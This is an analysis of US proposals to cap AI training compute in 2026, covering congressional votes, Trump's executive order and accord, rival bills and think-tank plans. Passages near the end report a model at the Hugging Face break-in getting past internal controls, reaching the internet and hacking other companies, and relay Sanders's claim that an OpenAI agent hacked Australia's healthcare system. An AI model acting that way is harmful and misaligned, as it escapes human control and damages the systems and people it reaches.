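A bill begins in committee, where the chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. The House can then pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can keep a debate going until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If the President vetoes the bill, Congress can still enact it with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill closest to a cap, was still in committee in early November. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version was before the House Oversight Committee and the Senate version was before the Senate Commerce Committee. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Associated Press reported that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

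Both versions, like all unpassed bills, lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the new Congress, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports. The bill will get a new number and start again in committee.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). By 1 December they had won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the outgoing Congress, Republicans had majorities of 53 to 47 in the Senate and 218 to 212 in the House (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). The table shows how many Republicans a cap would need at each step if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

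| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed until 3 January | Republicans needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | Simple majority | 4 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | Two-thirds | 75 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | Two-thirds | 20 | 11 |

The elections make it much easier for Congress to pass a cap. The House could pass it even if 41 Democrats voted against it. The Senate is harder, because each Democratic vote lost would have to be replaced by another Republican vote. Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, as Senate majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017, if enough of their senators agreed.

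None of this would prevent a veto. Overriding one would require about a quarter of Republican senators and more than one in six House Republicans to defy their own President. Trump said just before the election that if Democrats won he would "become Mr. Veto", but added that he and the Democrats would probably make deals at some point.

Supporters might try to put a cap into a budget bill, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate, though Trump could still veto it. The rules for such bills exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose, so a ban on training would be excluded. A tax on large training runs might qualify. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a tax of the same amount would double the price. Anthropic spends roughly that much on compute and infrastructure in a day and a half, if Epoch AI's estimate is right,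 so the tax would raise money without stopping the run.

Attaching the cap to a bill that Congress has to pass is more promising. In Trump's first term, Congress overrode only one of his vetoes, on the annual defence bill, with 81 votes to 13 in the Senate in January 2021. Lau and colleagues report that, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, the leaders of both parties in the House said they would support adding restrictions on chip sales to this year's defence bill. Those restrictions would limit what China may buy but leave American companies free to train models of any size. The 2021 override succeeded because both parties wanted the rest of the bill. A cap might lose the bill so many Republican votes that an override would fail, or that the bill would never pass the Senate.

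### What Trump has signed and said

The administration's most formal position is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains the order's text, directs officials to design a voluntary review system. A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Training compute plays no part in the decision, so the system could cover a model trained with 10^24 operations and leave out one trained with 10^28 that did poorly on the tests.

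The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from claiming that the section gives them a power to license, but it doesn't prevent Congress from creating one, and Trump or a later President could revoke the order at any time. The wording is therefore narrower than The Standard suggests when it describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing.

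It is still good evidence of what Trump would sign. He says in the order's opening section that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He would probably object even more to a cap than to a licence, because a cap is stricter.

Trump was reluctant to accept even voluntary review. He cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked an earlier draft of the order, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He signed a version twelve days later, so he can change his mind quickly, but that order imposes no duties on developers. Three months later, the details of the review system were still secret, and a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked him to release them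 (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The Sanders-Casar bill would conflict with this position even without its pause on training, because it would create a new cabinet department.

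In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Trump rejected the idea on 14 September and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with no legal force, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor,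 so the companies choose their own (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

A company could keep all these promises while training a model with 10^28 operations. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This is the best sign that Trump might accept some binding AI law, although the steps are monitoring, audits and board oversight. At the signing, he also described AI as a race against China with one winner and probably no second place, a view that gives him little reason to slow American companies.

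The same day, he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. This creates a problem for Sanders and Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence. In the administration's vocabulary, the bill's title now sounds like a ban on all AI, although a court would apply the definition in the bill.

### What the other bills would let the government stop

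Several other bills would let officials intervene in AI development, or require companies to be able to stop their own systems. To compare them with a cap, suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and nobody has found anything dangerous about it.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Could the run go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A company's AI development, if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes |
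| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing by itself, but companies must be able to shut their systems down | Yes |
| Data-centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Construction of large AI data centres | Yes, in a data centre that already exists |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | AI companies without a federal charter, and systems that inspectors shut down in an emergency | Yes, if the company has a charter |
| S. 2938 | Release of systems whose developers refuse federal testing | Yes |
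| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All training at 10^25 operations and above during the pause | No |

The FRONTIER Act has come furthest in negotiations between the parties. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the two representatives divided it up. Eleven of the resulting bills, on subjects such as research, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead.

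The bill would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report accidents and submit to independent audits. Larger companies would have heavier duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

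The bill's power to suspend development is the closest thing to a cap in any of the bipartisan bills. In one way it goes further than a cap, because the Secretary of Commerce could use it against a dangerous project of any size at a covered company. But the Secretary would first need evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, which a cap would not require. A developer with 200,000 H100s could finish the run in the example in about four weeks, and evidence of danger might appear only when somebody tested the finished model.

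Courts would probably reject a later Secretary's attempt to turn this power into a cap by declaring that every run above 10^27 operations poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The wording concerns the actions of a particular company, and under the major questions doctrine judges would want much clearer permission from Congress before letting an official limit a whole industry.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut down those systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. The bill doesn't limit training compute, but the switch would help enforce a cap, because officials could order a company to use it when a training run reached the limit.

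Sanders's data-centre moratorium would slow the growth of computing power without restricting how companies use the chips they already have. Grok 4's training used fifty times the threshold of the Sanders-Casar pause, and xAI did it in a data centre that existed before anyone proposed the moratorium. The effect on the largest runs would grow over several years as companies ran out of room for new chips.

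The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, is still an outline. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) adds that no company could own both the computers and the AI systems running on them, and that risky systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. The charter requirement could restrain the largest developers more than a compute cap would, since Congress could refuse to let a company exist in its present form. It would also require Congress to vote on individual companies, giving each a strong reason to lobby.

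### What changes in January

From January, Democratic chairs will decide which AI bills get hearings. Robert Garcia of California, whom NPR expects to lead the House Oversight Committee, could give the Sanders-Casar bill a hearing without Republican votes if the bill is referred there again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause on advanced AI to top the party's agenda on the first day.

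They will also be able to issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. Even if no bill passes, a committee could demand figures on how much compute the leading companies use, which the companies don't publish. Members could then see how many models a limit of 10^26 operations would affect, instead of relying on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten. Hearings would also put evidence of the danger on record, which would make a court more likely to uphold a later cap.

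The committees plan to investigate other matters, including Nvidia's chip sales, the use of AI in surveillance and Google's treatment of schools, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' role, according to Lau and colleagues.

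A larger majority may even make a law less likely in the short term. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill, and she may go ahead without him. His version would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, accident reports and risk disclosure. Hers would let stricter state laws stand and allow federal officials to order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. Democrats can pass her version in the House without Republican votes, but they need at least four Republicans in the Senate and Trump's signature, and the White House wants the limit on state laws more than any other part of the bill.

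A cap would be harder to win support for than either version. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) identifies the leading proposals in Congress as safety standards, continuous evaluation, incident reports, transparency rules and kill switches. Lawmakers haven't agreed on which of these to put in a final bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for overlap with the White House's March proposals, which include protecting children and keeping electricity prices down. A limit on training would not fit among those proposals.

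The Associated Press reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development. Moran will also help lead a new AI safety caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties. But an override would need 11 Republican senators to vote for a ban on large training runs over their President's objection, which is a much bigger step than supporting a kill switch. A severe accident could quickly persuade them. It might also change Trump's mind, in which case Congress wouldn't need an override.

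Events have already become more alarming without having that effect. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system and pointed to recent disruptions in air travel and banking (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Common Dreams reports that he spoke after Anthropic announced a halt to work on its most advanced models. He said the disruptions could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns", but his account doesn't establish that AI caused all of them.

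### What voters have been asked

Americans are worried about AI, and supporters of a pause often cite this as evidence of public support. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that works with the Associated Press, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". In a Politico poll, about two-thirds said there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

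Neither poll asked about a limit on training compute, and people who share the fear these answers describe can want different laws. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might support a pause, or might prefer strict audits or making companies pay for the damage their models cause. Supporting a pause also doesn't imply supporting a compute limit. A voter might want development to stop until safety rules exist and then let companies train models of any size that pass the tests. Another might accept a permanent limit but want it far above 10^25 operations, though few people outside the field could say whether that is a large number.

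Opposition to data centres is stronger and has already changed local law. Giella reports that 70% of Americans told Gallup they oppose the construction of AI data centres in their area, nearly half of them strongly, and that voters in November passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict such projects. More than half of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. NPR describes a campaign about the cost of living and corruption, but both accounts can be true because many people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. Someone who votes against a data centre for that reason would object just as much if it ran a thousand small models instead of one very large one. These results therefore help Sanders's construction moratorium much more than a cap.

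A new group called Irreplaceable hopes to turn this unease into support for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its campaign, launched in early December with a budget of at least $1 million, is modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons production. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the group, expects Republican resistance to break suddenly. In 1982 voters approved the nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states that held statewide ballots on it, and in 1983 the House passed a resolution supporting it by 278 votes to 149. President Reagan opposed the freeze, the Senate rejected it later that year, and it never became law.

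## What near-term proposals ask for instead

Several prominent plans for AI policy from 2025 and 2026 leave out a cap on training compute. No single authority ruled the idea out, and few of their writers discuss it. Some reject bans in general, some reject compute as a legal measure, and others ask for different things. The AI Futures Project comes closest to a cap because its first option is a temporary halt to frontier training, although it doesn't set any of its limits as a number of computing operations.

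### Slowing down without a number

In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about automating AI research. They believed that companies were close to automating it fully and that doing so would be dangerous. They asked the US government to work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of this research. The request is broad enough that signatories could favor either a compute cap or a voluntary agreement.

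Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more specific in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. None of the three is a limit on operations, though companies that coordinated their pace might agree on one.

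IFP proposed 23 measures in response to the employees' letter. It takes "pacing" to mean that officials first work out which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what point they become so. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. IFP thinks AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today.

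IFP doesn't think the evidence yet justifies even this, so its 23 measures are meant as preparation. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year, and earlier recommended that the office have a staff of 184. A new consortium of government and industry would build tools to verify what AI chips are being used for. Other measures would tighten export controls, protect models from theft, and make it easier to build power plants and data centres.

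IFP neither proposes nor discusses a cap. It criticises the proposed ban on new data centres as possibly "draconian", because the ban would slow AI research and stop people from using new computing power for other problems. Only the first objection applies to a cap, since companies could still build data centres and use them to run existing models.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes a national framework modelled on state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a programme to make society more resilient to AI risks. OpenAI calls the first proposal "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that California, New York and Illinois had tried first. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release, as thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* explains.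 None of these proposals is a limit on training, even though OpenAI describes AI systems that improve themselves as "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade".

By September OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing should combine joint action by AI companies with government measures that change their incentives, and promised concrete proposals "soon". If those proposals follow Lehane's wording, they will depend on what models can do, not on how many operations were used to train them.

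### Limiting how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project offers four options for slowing American developers. The simplest is to temporarily forbid any improvement of frontier models. The government could do this by requiring companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.

The second option would let research resume on a small scale. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety research is difficult to tell from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company secretly used that share to improve its models, its competitors would get the improvements too.

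Suppose a company has 200,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. One training run using all of them would reach 10^26 operations in two weeks. If the company were limited to 5% of them, or 10,000 chips, the run would take about nine and a half months, and the company could do no other research to improve its models in that time. A cap of 10^26 operations would stop the run at that total but leave the company free to use its other chips for experiments. The 5% limit would restrict both training and experiments, but a company could do twice as much by doubling its chips.

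The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when models were improving fastest, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect it to cause little delay. The rule would not limit the size of a training run.

Under the fourth option, outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1% chance of catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project thinks this would work best if officials did it well, because everything else is only a proxy for risk. It admits that the assessments depend on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

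The project's wider list of possible designs includes absolute maximums, so a cap would fit its approach, but the project doesn't explain why none of its four options sets a fixed number of operations.

### Objections to bans and to compute thresholds

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case for waiting. It argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate, starting with reports to the government, protection for whistleblowers, better security and more expert staff.

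They don't discuss a cap, but they reject a ban on AI research, a moratorium on data centres, and licensing that would let companies develop only systems they have already shown to be safe. They think such rules could do more harm than the dangers the rules are meant to prevent, partly because authoritarian countries would continue the research. They also think governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Finally, they see no realistic chance that a research ban or a moratorium will soon become law.

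Winter and Bullock are also wary of fixing a threshold in statute, because it goes out of date as smaller models become more capable. They would let an agency update it. This helps with reporting rules, but under a cap the agency would be changing how much training compute is legal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to using a model's training compute to decide which developers the law covers, but take no position on a cap. They would cover companies instead, for instance any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company can endanger the public through weak security or a disloyal employee, whatever the size of its models, and it can run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

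Their list of counting problems is a serious objection to a cap:

- Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy. If a run planned at 8 × 10^25 operations repeats 30% of its work, the chips perform 1.04 × 10^26. The law has to specify whether the repeated work counts.
- A future model might keep learning from its users after release. If that learning counts as training, its total will rise for as long as people use it, and could eventually pass any cap.
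- A large model might invent a better design for a small one. Someone has to decide whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total.

Congress could borrow part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach and apply a limit of 10^26 operations only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI. Even if it later had to lower the limit, universities and small firms would remain exempt. Inspectors would still have to count operations, but at far fewer places.

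The table separates what these people have said from the likely reasons they leave a cap out.

| Proposal | Would it limit training? | What its supporters say that bears on a cap | Likely further reason (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | No | A ban on data centres could be "draconian" | A cap is costly if the risks turn out to be small |
| AI Futures Project | Yes, by a temporary halt or by limits on the use of chips | Limits on compute are only a proxy for risk | A cap on each run leaves companies free to do more experiments |
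| Winter and Bullock | No | Bans may do more harm than good and can't pass; fixed thresholds go out of date | A cap commits the government before it knows enough |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No position | Training compute is hard to count and a poor guide to danger | A ban needs a more exact count than a reporting rule |
| OpenAI | Not in the blueprint's three parts | Regulation should be "capability-based" | A cap would stop its own largest runs |
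| Amodei and the employees' letter | Possibly, depending on how they define pacing | The frontier should advance at a deliberate pace | None clear |

### A cap measured against IFP's criteria

IFP uses five criteria to choose near-term measures. A measure should:

1. Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible.
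3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. Avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

IFP has not applied them to a cap, so the following example does not represent its view. Suppose Congress bans training any model with more than 10^26 operations but lets companies keep using and repairing larger models they have already trained.

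The cap meets the first criterion poorly. It would block a harmless weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, while a company could still use its existing models to automate research. A company with 200,000 H100s could also train a new model just under the limit every two weeks. The cap isn't arbitrary, because it targets the most capable general models, but IFP asks for a closer fit.

It does much better on the second. People could keep using existing models, and chips would become available to run them. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 200,000 H100s about ten weeks, so stopping at 10^26 frees the chips for about eight of those weeks. But a cap alone doesn't require the company to serve customers, so it might use that time for more experiments instead.

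The third criterion is the hardest for a cap to meet. If large models turn out to be safe, a cap will have made the country give up whatever those models could have done for medicine or science. It might still bring some benefit, such as more time to fix insecure software, but the country would have given up a lot to get it. A report on a training run is useful even if nothing goes wrong.

On the fourth, the cap would help some cautious companies and hurt others. A company that wants to go slowly would no longer have to fear an American competitor training a far larger model. But a company that had already held back a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be barred from starting it, while a less careful competitor kept the large model it had rushed to finish. The cap would also hold back the United States while other countries continued.

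The fifth is closer than it looks. A cap needs inspectors who can stop a company's work, and an official might raise or lower the limit to please a friend. But Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the President's voluntary review scheme already works as an involuntary licensing system for new models. He writes that the administration withdrew public access to one of Anthropic's models, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to win approval. A published limit of 10^26 operations is much less open to that kind of abuse because everyone can read it.

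The cap therefore fails the third criterion, mostly fails the first, could meet the second if Congress drafted it well, and has mixed results on the other two. This explains why a cap would not belong on IFP's list, but it doesn't show that a cap is a bad idea. Almost any rule that stops a valuable activity will look wasteful if the danger turns out not to exist. IFP chose the third criterion because it is unsure how large the danger is, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely would have much less reason to insist on that criterion.

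### Whether there is time to prepare

Supporters of a cap can object that preparation helps only if it finishes before the danger arrives. Winter and Bullock say building the necessary institutions takes years. Altman wants OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI might be able to build its own successor within one to two years. If Congress funded a larger testing office in 2027 and it took three years to hire and train its staff, the office would not be ready until 2030.

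Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so these dates are weak evidence by themselves. The AI Futures Project's own median estimates for AI that can fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, which measures AI abilities, that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP also notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in overall progress. Even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, because researchers would run short of compute or good ideas. If the later dates are right, three years of preparation would be enough.

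Planning to act later is also risky. The AI Futures Project warns that the government may change its mind, or that by the time everybody agrees AI has reached a dangerous level, it may already have passed a worse one. Some of the project's members think aggressive pacing today would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly, but all support starting with something moderate. Their main suggestion is a trial in which companies use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research.

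A limit also takes time to set up, but a simple one takes less. The AI Futures Project claims that the United States could require a pause with essentially no further preparation, and IFP agrees that domestic enforcement may be possible without new technology, through the threat of legal action. A complete halt is easier to check than a cap of 10^26 operations because any large training run would be illegal, so an employee could report one without knowing how much compute it had used. To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to work out whether the run had passed the limit. The AI Futures Project's claim is therefore more convincing for a short pause than for a lasting cap.

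### Popular measures and sufficient ones

Another complaint is that these lists put what Congress might pass ahead of what would work. Winter and Bullock use political realism as an argument for their plan, and tell people who want stricter rules to support it while campaigning for more. That is sensible tactical advice, but a measure can be popular because it changes very little. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes this criticism of OpenAI's September requests. A large AI company already does everything on the list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors.

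OpenAI wants a national framework modelled partly on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the failure behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, when its internal controls did not stop a model from reaching the internet and hacking other companies. IFP would close this gap with mandatory incident reports. But officials would learn of a break-in only after it had happened, and nothing in IFP's list would let officials stop the company's next training run.

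A cap of 10^26 operations might not have prevented the break-in either, because models below that limit can already attack computers. More safety staff and better isolation would address the failure directly. The case for a cap depends on the possibility that future models might escape even good controls, and the July incident is only indirect evidence about such models.

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They write that if very powerful AI is about to arrive and serious dangers are appearing, a stronger response could be "both necessary and politically inevitable". They disagree with supporters of a cap mainly about timing and how much officials would learn by waiting.

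### What a later cap could reuse

The best reply to both complaints is that much of this preparation would also help to enforce a cap. The government can't limit how companies use their chips unless it can find the chips and read the training logs. IFP wants a registry of AI chips, government staff inside the leading companies, and tools that verify how data centres are being used. Winter and Bullock want regular reports, followed by audits. They estimate that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would require auditors who know what every large group of chips is doing, which is most of what a cap would require.

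IFP's proposal covers only part of what a cap would need. It asks companies to publish how much compute they use for pre-training, post-training and other work, but IFP opposes making this a legal duty, so a company close to a future limit could decline. The staff it proposes placing inside companies would observe and advise, but their listed powers don't include stopping a training run. For a cap, Congress would have to pass a law that requires the reporting and creates the power to stop a run.

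Some near-term proposals would make a later cap harder to enforce. IFP wants the United States to build far more power capacity and data centres to stay ahead of China. It cites a projection that a single training run could draw 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 4 gigawatts would power about 2.9 million H100s, which would reach 10^26 operations in about a day, and newer chips would get there sooner. Inspectors would then have hours to notice a violation, compared with perhaps two weeks today, unless Congress had set a higher limit or required an automatic shut-off.

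Congress could ease the timing problem by passing a cap that stays inactive until a named event occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend such conditional rules, and IFP suggests events that might trigger action, such as an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption. The reporting duties and inspection powers could start at once, and the limit would take effect without another vote. But somebody would have to certify that the event had happened, under heavy pressure from companies and perhaps from the President. Developers would also know that a limit was coming, so they would have a reason to finish their largest runs first.
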